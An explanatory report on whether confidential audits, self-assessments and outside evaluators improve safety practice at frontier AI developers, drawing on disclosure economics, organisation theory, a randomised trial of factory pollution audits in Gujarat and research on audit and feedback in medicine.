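# Do private audits and voluntary self-assessments improve safety practice at AI developers?

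## What private audits and self-assessments are, and what would count as improvement

The companies that build the most capable AI models examine their own safety practice, and some let outsiders examine it under confidentiality agreements. Safety practice means everything a developer does to keep its models from causing harm, including testing them, building safeguards against misuse, protecting them from theft, and deciding whether they are fit for release. These examinations may lead a company to work more safely, or they may produce a report without changing how the company works.

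The question became pressing in September 2026, when leading developers promised to let outside assessors in, though no law required it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outsiders lasting access close to that of its own staff. Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator. NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, took the accord as a sign that no government regulation was coming for now. If so, voluntary reviews will have to do much of what compulsory inspections do in aviation or banking.

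### Self-assessment, private audit, evaluation

A self-assessment is a developer's own examination of its safety practice, with or without a standard questionnaire. The company may set up a separate, strict team to check on its engineers, but it still sets that team's budget and decides what to do with its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt such checks even when nobody is dishonest. Developers may not fully understand the risks their systems create outside the company, and members of close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release also have a conflict of interest, because their employer earns money by releasing it.

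A private audit is an examination by outsiders who have access to non-public information. This information can include a model's inner workings, how the company trained it, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. The findings go to the developer, and the public sees them only in part, with the developer's consent, or never.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how far an auditor can trust what a company hands over. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The best current work reaches only the lowest level, in their judgement, and nobody yet has the technical means for the upper two. An honest auditor today can therefore repeat a developer's mistakes or lies without knowing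 it.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. For example, they might ask it to break into a practice computer network, or watch whether it lies when a lie would help it finish a task. Some writers, including Brundage and colleagues, also use the word for examinations of whole organisations, but the narrow sense is useful because it separates facts about a model from facts about a company. An evaluation can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but it takes an audit to show that managers knew this and released the model without a safeguard. A developer could do well on every evaluation and still do badly in an audit if, for instance, it gave the testers a different version of the model from the one it later sold.

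### Who carries out the audit, and who reads it

"Outside" is a loose term that can include a contractor the developer chooses. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by businesses. Accenture therefore has something to lose by writing a harsh report, though this doesn't show that its reviewers will go easy on Anthropic.

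An independent body should have no such stake. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, set minimum conditions for independence in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026): the developer does not own or govern the evaluator, does no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on what it finds. Accenture would have trouble meeting the second condition if its other work for Anthropic is at all large. Nonprofit evaluators come closer to independence, but they too need the developer's goodwill to get access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that experts have raised this worry because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Independence is better understood as a matter of degree.

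Who reads an audit matters at least as much as who writes it, because readers differ in what they can do about the findings. Managers always see the findings and can fix the problems or ignore them. A board of directors can overrule the managers. A regulator can impose penalties, customers can leave, and the public can embarrass a company or press for legislation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that under the White House accord, outside auditors report to a committee of independent directors, who are responsible for ensuring that the company fixes what the auditors find. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to executives and the board, in some cases to regulators as well, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

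Contracts largely settle in advance what an outside evaluator can publish. A redaction right lets the developer remove non-public information from the evaluator's report, while a publication veto lets it block the report entirely. Reuters reported that the evaluators with the least access to Anthropic need its approval to publish, whereas METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it may question in public. Both arrangements are private audits under the definition above, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effects.

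### One finding at four levels

An audit can change a company's documents, procedures, decisions, or the outcomes that follow from them. A hypothetical case shows how much these changes differ.

A developer has released a model that can answer advanced questions in biology. The managers who approved the release relied on a filter, a second program that reads each question and blocks those that could help someone make a pathogen. An auditor asks for the filter's test results and learns that engineers tested it on the previous model but never on the current one. The auditor reports this to management in confidence.

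The easiest way for a developer to respond to an audit or self-assessment is to change a document. For example, it can add a rule to its safety policy that staff must test every safeguard on the model it protects.

Changing a procedure takes more work. Engineers add a step to the release process that blocks a launch until someone attaches the filter's test results, and one named manager is responsible for that step.

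Some months later, the next model is ready. The filter does badly in its test on questions written in Korean or Turkish, and the sales staff have already promised customers a date. The audit has changed a decision if the company postpones the launch and repairs the filter, but not if a vice-president signs an exception and the company releases the model, even though the policy and the procedure both exist.

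The audit has improved outcomes if fewer people obtain dangerous help than would have without it. A postponed launch does not guarantee this, because the people of most concern may have been getting around the filter by a route that nobody tested.

Organisational researchers call such gaps decoupling. The gap can be between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work (the vice-president's exception) or between its practices and their intended results (the filter that works while attackers go round it). When a company closes the gap and the change outlasts the people who made it, researchers call this organisational learning.

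A revised document is weak evidence of safer practice. A company can write one in an afternoon, and the same company usually judges whether staff have followed it. Companies revise policies for many reasons unrelated to audits, such as a new product or a new law, and a revision can loosen a commitment as easily as tighten it. Stronger evidence would come from the cycle that Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR, in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before they decide on release. In the invented case, a second set of test results for the filter would be better evidence than new wording in the policy.

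Documents can still provide some evidence of improvement. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares AI companies' early safety frameworks to the first version of a product, deliberately rough and open to improvement. He suggests that critics focus less on rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions they list. Counting revisions seems a poor measure for the reasons just given, though it is a bad sign if a framework stays the same while the models change every few months. Checking whether companies resolve their open questions is a better measure. For example, if a company writes that it doesn't know whether its filter works in other languages and publishes test results a year later, someone must have tested the filter.

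### Three views of what private audits do

One view, called here the candour view, is that confidentiality makes useful audits possible. Staff talk more freely when their words won't reach the press or a court, and lawyers let auditors see records that they would never let a company publish. The auditors then find more problems, and the company fixes more of them. Anthropic makes the argument about access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows this information to evaluators, who pass on evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues agree that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential.

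The last step in the argument is the weakest, because secrecy may help an auditor discover the untested filter but does not make the company test it. It is also unclear how much secrecy people need to speak candidly. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for both frank one-to-one conversations with staff and public release of findings, with redactions only for a limited time, so its signatories evidently think the two are compatible.

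Sceptics argue that private audits and self-assessments mainly produce compliance records. The developer chooses the auditor, influences the scope and timing of the work, and often decides what the public will learn. The auditor wants to be hired again, so both sides can be satisfied with a tidy report that leads to new policies and perhaps a new committee. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, warn that it could turn into a "checkbox exercise" unless someone keeps its quality high. If the sceptics are right, researchers should find many changes in documents, some in procedures, and very few in decisions or outcomes.

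The leverage view is that private audits work only when outside pressure gives the developer a reason to act on the findings. That pressure might come from a regulator who can fine the company, an insurer who can raise its premium, or a public that will read the report. Amodei likens embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for long periods, to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor has the authority of the state and can force changes that the bank dislikes, while an evaluator invited by the developer can only report and perhaps publish. By November 2026 Amodei was proposing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that legislation cover auditing and embedded evaluators.

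On the leverage view, confidentiality is not in itself an obstacle, since a regulator can read a report that the public never sees. This view is partly compatible with the candour view. The candour view is mostly about how auditors discover problems, while the leverage view is about why companies fix them, and a working audit may need both. Comparing audits of similar depth, some with an outside penalty attached and some without, would help distinguish the two views. The candour view predicts that companies will make substantial repairs in both groups, and the leverage view predicts this only where there is a penalty.

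### Why the effects are hard to measure

Suppose three developers each commission a confidential audit and publish nothing. At the first, the auditors find no serious problem. At the second, they find a dangerous flaw, and the company repairs it within a week. At the third, they find the same flaw, and the company does nothing. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Because confidentiality hides successes as well as failures, the lack of visible improvement is not good evidence that private audits fail.

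The cases that become public are a biased sample. When publication needs the developer's consent, the published cases tend to be ones that make the developer look good. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. Outsiders know about these tests because the parties chose to disclose them. Leaks and accident investigations instead reveal cases in which a company ignored a warning. Someone's conclusion about whether private audits work will therefore depend on whether they collect published case studies or disaster reports.

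Even a full set of audit findings would not always show whether the audit improved safety practice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in better safeguards beforehand. If they do, the improvement comes before the audit begins, and the report contains nothing remarkable, just as a lax auditor's report would.

Comparing audited companies with unaudited ones can mislead when audits are voluntary, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose five careful developers have one serious incident each per year and five careless ones have three. If only the careful five sign up for audits, and the audits achieve nothing, a researcher who compares the groups a year later will still find that the audited companies have a third as many incidents, and may well credit the audits. This selection bias can also make a useful audit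 look harmful, if troubled companies are the ones that volunteer. According to NPR, Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents. Comparing a company with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, with or without an auditor.

In July 2023, seven AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. A year later, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and published the results in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). The companies reported more red-teaming (probing a model for flaws) and more watermarking of AI-generated content. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the replies, said it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway.

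It is hard to judge audits by their effect on outcomes, because the worst outcomes are rare and there are few developers. Suppose each of six developers has a 2% chance of a catastrophic incident in any year, and good audits would cut this to 1% (both figures are invented). Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 30% without the audits and about 55% with them. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the audits had worked, and one catastrophe would be only weak evidence that they had not. Researchers can measure effects on outcomes more reliably in industries with hundreds of factories or thousands of hospitals, where accidents are common enough to count.

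## What theory predicts about confidentiality, disclosure and learning

Economic models predict what a company that cares only about its own costs would do with an auditor's findings, but they cannot show whether audits have made AI safer. The models developed from a simpler case in which a seller knows how good a product is, buyers don't, and the seller decides how much to tell them.

### Why silence should count as bad news

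Around 1980, economists found that such a seller would tell buyers everything, even if no law required it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the reasoning with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label is blank, buyers reason that a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" to get a better price, so the box must be empty. If the seller writes "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well write the true number.

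Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can withhold any piece of his data but can't falsify it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom suggests that the model also fits a regulated company trying to persuade its regulator.

If AI developers were in this position, confidentiality would hardly matter. A developer with a clean audit would publish it. One with a minor problem would also publish, to avoid being suspected of a major one, and everyone would assume that an unpublished audit was damning. But companies do not behave this way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much AI companies disclose, found that only 4 of 13 had evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. If customers assumed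 the worst about companies that did not report results, as the theory predicts, the other nine, including Amazon and Meta, would have had a strong reason to report them.

### Where the argument fails

The buyer has to know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom states a demanding version of this condition, in which buyers must be able to verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't verify such a claim from an AI developer, and often they don't know whether an audit took place.

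A seller can conceal bad news more easily when buyers are unsure what the seller knows. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a test of a product's quality is occasionally inconclusive. Sellers with good results announce them, while sellers with bad results stay silent and look like those who learned nothing. Buyers then think somewhat better of the bad product than they should. An AI developer can easily do the same, because its tests can also be inconclusive. A model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may be unable to do it or may only have needed a better prompt.

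Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer does best to assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. If a developer publishes five of an auditor's 50 findings, a careful reader should assume that the other 45 are no better than the worst of the five, but can't tell whether they are slightly worse or alarming.

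Publishing an audit can also harm the developer by helping attackers, revealing trade secrets or supplying evidence for a lawsuit. Grossman warned that his result does not hold when disclosure has a cost. A developer with a fairly good report might therefore keep it private, and the public can't tell that developer from one with a terrible report.

Buyers can easily count apples, and anyone can check a diamond's weight after the sale. Grossman contrasts the diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's claim that "our safeguards are robust" is closer to the doctor's. For qualities that are hard to check, Grossman suggests a warranty. If a car manufacturer promises to pay for every breakdown, buyers don't need to understand how the car was built. In principle, a developer could similarly promise to pay for harm from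 its models, and customers would learn something if it refused.

### Why compulsory publication can discourage testing

Unlike a seller who already knows how many apples he has, a developer has to look for flaws, and whether it looks depends on what it must do with the results. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found, paradoxically, that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

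Suppose half of all products are worth 100 to buyers, the other half are worth nothing, and a test is free. If sellers may keep their results private, buyers who see no result will suspect that the seller ran the test and hid a failure. They offer nothing, so the seller has to test and publish to sell at all. If the law instead makes sellers publish every result, a seller who has published nothing can't have run the test, so buyers treat the product as average and offer 50. Testing would then replace a certain 50 with an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is no better on average and worse if the test costs anything.

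Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply similar reasoning to dangerous products. When companies aren't liable for harm, mandatory disclosure lets consumers act on whatever the companies know about risks. But companies learn more about risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. Either rule can be better overall, depending on which effect is larger.

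However, less testing can still be enough. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that a right to silence leads people to acquire more information than is good for society, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. Some tests only help a seller get a higher price without improving the product, so society loses little if nobody runs them. A safety audit is more useful than such tests, at least when someone acts on its findings.

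Shavell's result also assumes that seller and buyer know equally little before any test, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. That assumption seldom fits AI developers. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. If she must show buyers any surveyor's report, she may prefer not to hire a surveyor, so that buyers take her house for an ordinary one. The owners with the strongest suspicions therefore avoid surveys, although they need them most. In the same way, a developer whose engineers have already seen worrying signs has the most reason to avoid an audit whose findings will be published.

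In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, only the buyer can repair the house, so a secret report does no good and compulsory disclosure is better. Secrecy can be better when the seller can make repairs before the sale. AI developers can similarly retrain a model or add a safeguard before release. This is probably the best theoretical argument for confidential audits, though it applies only to repairs the developer finds worth making.

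They also examine a compromise in which the seller must disclose the findings, but only after the contract is signed. The seller then has less incentive to investigate than under a right to silence, but more than under immediate disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum's idea of redactions that expire is similar, because it gives a developer time to repair a flaw before others read about it. The comparison is loose, since a home seller already has the buyer's money when the findings are disclosed, while a developer is still selling the same model and has more to lose from late disclosure.

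A right to silence is also easy to lose. Bar-Gill and Porat note that a buyer can ask the seller, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, the seller no longer has that right. A journalist or legislator can ask a developer the same question, and once the developer has announced an audit, refusing to discuss the results begins to look like bad news. A rule that made developers reveal only whether an audit had taken place could therefore restore some of the pressure to disclose in Grossman's example, without requiring them to publish any findings.

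### A worked example

Imagine a developer that doesn't know whether its model has a certain flaw. The chance that the flaw exists is 0.3. If it exists and nobody repairs it, it will cost the developer 20 in lost customers, compensation and emergency work. An audit costs 1 and always finds the flaw if it is there. (All the numbers are invented, and the unit could be a million dollars.)

If repair costs 12, a confidential audit saves the developer 8 whenever the flaw exists. The average saving is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is more than the audit's price of 1. The developer therefore buys the audit and repairs the flaw if it exists, without outside pressure, as the candour view predicts.

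Now suppose the developer must publish every finding, and that publication costs it 6 in bad press and legal trouble even after a repair. Finding and repairing the flaw then costs 18 instead of 12, so the audit saves only 2 when the flaw exists, or 0.6 on average. That is less than the audit's cost of 1, so the developer no longer wants the audit, and a flaw it would have repaired in private stays in the model.

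A private audit is much less useful if repair costs 25. The developer would rather lose 20 than pay 25, so it doesn't fix the flaw even when it knows about it. It may still buy the audit if the certificate is worth more than 1, for example because a large customer asks for one. The auditor then reports the flaw, the managers file the report without acting on it, and the customer still gets a certificate. Sceptics suspect that many private audits end this way.

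Outside pressure can lead the developer to repair a flaw it would otherwise leave alone. If the public learns of an unrepaired flaw and this brings a penalty of 10, leaving the flaw alone costs 30 instead of 20, so the developer prefers to pay 25 for the repair. But it wouldn't volunteer for an audit whose findings are published. Without an audit, it expects to lose 0.3 × 20 = 6. With one, it pays 1 for the audit and has a 0.3 chance of paying 25 for the repair, which comes to 8.5 on average, even if publication itself costs nothing. It would agree only if going unaudited cost it more than another 2.5, perhaps through a higher insurance premium or customers' suspicion.

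Publishing audit results therefore makes a developer more willing to fix flaws but less willing to look for them. Lawmakers can preserve the pressure to fix flaws by requiring audits, and customers or insurers can do the same by penalising companies that go without one. Even then, a developer that would rather not know about its flaws can press for a narrow scope or a short visit.

The figure of 20 covers only the developer's own losses. If the flaw would also do 30 of harm to other people, a repair that costs 25 is worthwhile for society, but the developer still won't make it. If a court would make the developer pay for that harm too, leaving the flaw alone would cost it 50. A private audit would then be worth 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, and the developer would buy the audit and repair the flaw in secret. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar general result: under strict liability, where a company pays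 for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effects. So the outside pressure in the leverage view can come from liability rather than publication. Liability works less well against catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

### Lawsuits and the fear of written records

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for flaws. If liability depends on whether the company was careless, an audit report showing that managers knew about a flaw is strong evidence against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes how insurers and their customers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers after an incident. They suppress the findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so other companies never learn from them. The evidence for this comes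 from cyber insurance, and the paper predicts that the same will happen with AI.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar incentive for developers to leave dangers out of their records when they have no duty to document them. It cites a legal guide on how to write company documents to minimise the risk of litigation. An engineer who follows such advice might raise a concern in person instead of by email. An auditor who later reads the files would then miss it, however much access the contract allows.

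Reformers disagree about the remedy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* favours more exposure. Developers have a reason to take care if they must keep records that would reveal carelessness to courts and the public. Others want to make candour safer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a safe harbour, modelled on environmental and financial regulation, that would legally protect companies taking part in a reporting scheme. In the worked example with the cheaper repair, protection that cut the cost of publication from 6 to 4 would make the audit worthwhile again, since 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

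A safe harbour that gives a company immunity just for holding a certificate leaves it with less reason to fix problems, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against this kind of arrangement. Brundage and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a company gets lower penalties or immunity only if it finds the problem through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. They would exclude some serious cases and any in which the company acted in bad faith.

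Limiting who receives the details can also lower the cost of disclosure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants wanted developers to share general lessons widely and reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also favoured safe harbours, so that companies would report risks early enough for others to act. If the trusted readers include a regulator, the penalty of 10 in the example can apply without most of the publication cost of 6, but the developer would still not want to disclose voluntarily.

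### What a paid certifier chooses to reveal

Unlike the auditor in the worked example, a commercial auditor has interests of its own, and these affect how much readers can learn from a certificate. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, asks what a certifier with no competitors would choose to reveal about the sellers who pay it. In a range of circumstances, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard.

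Suppose products' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and every seller buys a certificate that reveals almost nothing. Buyers then value a certified product at the average, 50. They assume an uncertified product is worthless and offer nothing for it. Every seller will therefore pay up to 50 for the certificate, even if its product is nearly worthless, and the certifier makes a great deal of money. The model predicts that AI developers might likewise pay well for the label "independently audited" even if customers learned very little from it.

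Models that give certifiers or sellers other choices also predict limited disclosure. In *Test Design*, sellers choose the test, and simple pass-or-fail certificates tend to dominate. In that model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard but tests fewer products. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a profit-seeking certifier leaves some sellers uninformed about their own products. A regulator who wanted transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take. If this carries over to AI, the public could learn more from a modest audit that every developer accepts than from a deep one that only a few buy.

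*Coarse Grades* gives some familiar examples. Underwriters Laboratory awards pass-or-fail labels to participating companies and typically keeps exact test results confidential. Energy Star, the voluntary American label for energy-efficient home products, shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory label on large appliances gives the expected energy use and cost.

Competition might increase disclosure, since Lizzeri finds that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn. But his model assumes that certifiers never lie, an assumption that the randomised trial of factory audits in Gujarat, India, tested with real auditors. Auditors competing for a developer's business could just as well compete by being lenient. The profit motive also explains less about non-profit evaluators such as METR.

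Lizzeri takes the quality of each product as given, whereas an audit is supposed to improve it. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose the product's quality. A certifier gives the seller more reason to make a good product, but quality remains lower than it would be if buyers knew everything. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) adds that a certifier has to reveal something to create this incentive, though under some conditions vaguer certificates encourage more investment in quality because they help keep the certifier honest. On these models, private audits with public summaries that reveal little should bring some improvement, but usually less than full disclosure would.

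### Formal rules and daily work

In all these models, a company behaves like a single person who learns what the auditor found and acts on it if doing so is in its interest. In a real company, the engineer who knows about a flaw may be five levels below the vice-president who approves the release. Organisation theory studies what happens between the engineer and the vice-president.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, is the classic account of decoupling. It argues that organisations adopt many formal rules and departments because outsiders expect them to. A school or hospital without them struggles to get money and recognition, whether or not they help it teach or heal. Following every rule would often disrupt the work, so the organisation keeps the rules for outsiders to see and lets staff carry on much as before. This rarely takes a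 deliberate lie. People assume good faith and keep inspections light, because a close inspection would expose the gap between the rules and the work. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a developer whose safety policy is mainly for show will welcome an auditor who checks that the policy exists but resist one who wants to watch a release meeting.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell updated this account in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argue that closer monitoring has made it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies. Organisations now more often carry out their policies at real expense, but with little evidence that the policies achieve their purpose. Suppose the developer with the untested biology filter now tests it before every release, but only with a hundred easy questions in English, and the filter always passes. An auditor who checks compliance will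 find nothing wrong. More frequent audits of the same kind won't help, and they will take up time that the engineers could have spent trying to break the filter.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, suggests in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors might miss this. He describes how auditing spread rapidly in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, well beyond company accounts. Auditors can seldom examine the work itself in detail, so they examine the systems by which an organisation controls its work. Organisations respond by creating records that auditors can check. Power saw two dangers. A special department may deal with the auditors and shield everyone else from them, or the auditors' demands may spread so far that staff neglect whatever they can't document. The book interprets a trend and doesn't measure how audits affect safety, so it is more useful for identifying what might go wrong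 than for estimating how often it does.

Even a company that takes a finding seriously may learn little from it. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's *Organizational Learning* (1978) distinguishes between correcting an error (single-loop learning) and questioning the rules that produced it (double-loop learning). A thermostat corrects an error when it turns on the heating in a cold room, but it can't evaluate its own temperature setting. When the developer learns that nobody tested the filter on the current model, it corrects the error by running the test. To question the rules, managers would have to ask why they approved a release without seeing any results, and whether they should have promised customers a date before the tests were complete.

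Asking whether a company's safety policy is any good is uncomfortable because the question concerns the people in charge. Argyris and Schön observed that people often act on different principles from those they profess, and that they avoid subjects that might embarrass them or their colleagues. This gives some support to the view that confidentiality encourages candour, since staff who fear press coverage have one more reason to keep quiet. But keeping findings from the public does not protect an engineer from an angry manager. An auditor hired only to check whether the company follows its policy also has little reason to ask whether the policy is any good.

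Some organisational researchers reply that policies adopted for show can eventually change how a company works. A company that wants to look responsible has to hire someone to run its safety reviews, and that person will probably want to do the job well. Colleagues come to rely on the reviews. New employees, who never knew the policy was for show, treat it as the normal way to work. Staff can also quote the company's public promises when a manager wants to skip a step. This seems most likely where employees already care about safety and some of them have the authority to delay a release. Without that authority, the new reviewers may become the kind of department Power describes, which deals with the auditors while the rest of the company works as before.

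This possibility complicates the economists' advice to make audits compulsory. A requirement ensures that companies look for flaws, but people may be more willing to question their own rules when they have chosen to do an audit, and may do the minimum when they are forced to. Studies of product recalls offer one way to test this, because companies make some recalls voluntarily and others under pressure from a regulator.

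## Randomised trials of audits, feedback and publication

A randomised trial avoids the selection bias of voluntary audits because researchers choose at random which companies get an audit, or which kind they get. With enough companies, the groups will be similar at the start, so the audits probably caused any large difference between them afterwards.

Searches of AI research papers up to late 2026 found no randomised trial of audits at AI developers. The closest experiments test how well auditors find failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in an AI system, both with and without an AI assistant. They succeeded in an average of 4.0% of attempts without the assistant and 14.2% with it. But 35 of the 71 never succeeded either way, so an auditor who finds no failures may lack the skill to find them. The experiment did not test whether a company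 would repair the failures people found. The evidence on that comes from factories and hospitals.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced compulsory environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

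Plants, auditors and the regulator agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

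Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform of pollution audits. They randomly assigned half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

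The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, so the trial compares two kinds of audit and can't show what would have happened without audits.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors who made up readings seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

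Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms. Many auditors in Gujarat, where they competed for clients, lied about their readings, whereas Lizzeri's model assumes that certifiers never lie.

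About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. About 57% of readings were within the legal limit in the old system and 60% in the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

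Pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants also risked much more from an honest audit report than most others did. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator warned it of closure or cut off its water or electricity in less than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases.

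This result supports the leverage view, but the effect of the threat of punishment depended on how easily plants could buy a clean report. The regulator could punish plants in both groups, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. That threat gave plants a reason to buy clean reports under the old system, and to pollute less once such reports became harder to buy. A law that punishes AI developers for bad audit results could similarly improve the reported results without improving safety practice if developers still choose and pay their auditors.

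The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could take the extra money without reporting more accurately. If back-checks were the only change, auditors would still gain clients by being known as lenient. Some evidence suggests that pay for accuracy had its own effect, since the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the bonuses began for all these auditors at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

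Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group avoided the audit and submitted no report, even though they risked closure. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the old system were among them, much like Bar-Gill and Porat's homeowners who avoid a survey.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. But the trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the effects might weaken if back-checkers eventually colluded with auditors.

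### Private feedback to health professionals

Every audit report in Gujarat went to a regulator, so medicine offers better evidence on whether findings can change practice without an outside penalty. In audit and feedback, someone measures how often a health professional follows a standard, such as prescribing a recommended drug, and shows the professional the result. The feedback usually stays within the clinic or hospital.

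Researchers have tested this technique in many randomised trials. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* describes two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, including one by the Toronto physician Noah Ivers and his colleagues. Both found small but often statistically reliable improvements. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that Ivers's team found benefits for patients as well as changes in what professionals did.

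Feedback costs little, so even a small improvement can be worth having. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to 70 of every 100 patients who need it, and feedback raises this to 74 (both figures are invented). The change would be hard to notice in a single clinic, but a national health service would treat thousands more people correctly.

Feedback tends to help more when professionals perform poorly to begin with and when it includes specific suggestions. If the same holds for AI developers, telling them "nobody has tested the biology filter on the current model" should be more useful than "testing could be more rigorous". Confidential audits should also help developers with weak safety practice more than those already working carefully.

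Researchers know much less about why feedback works well in one place and barely at all in another. Progress has been slow enough that Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014) called a review of the field *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*

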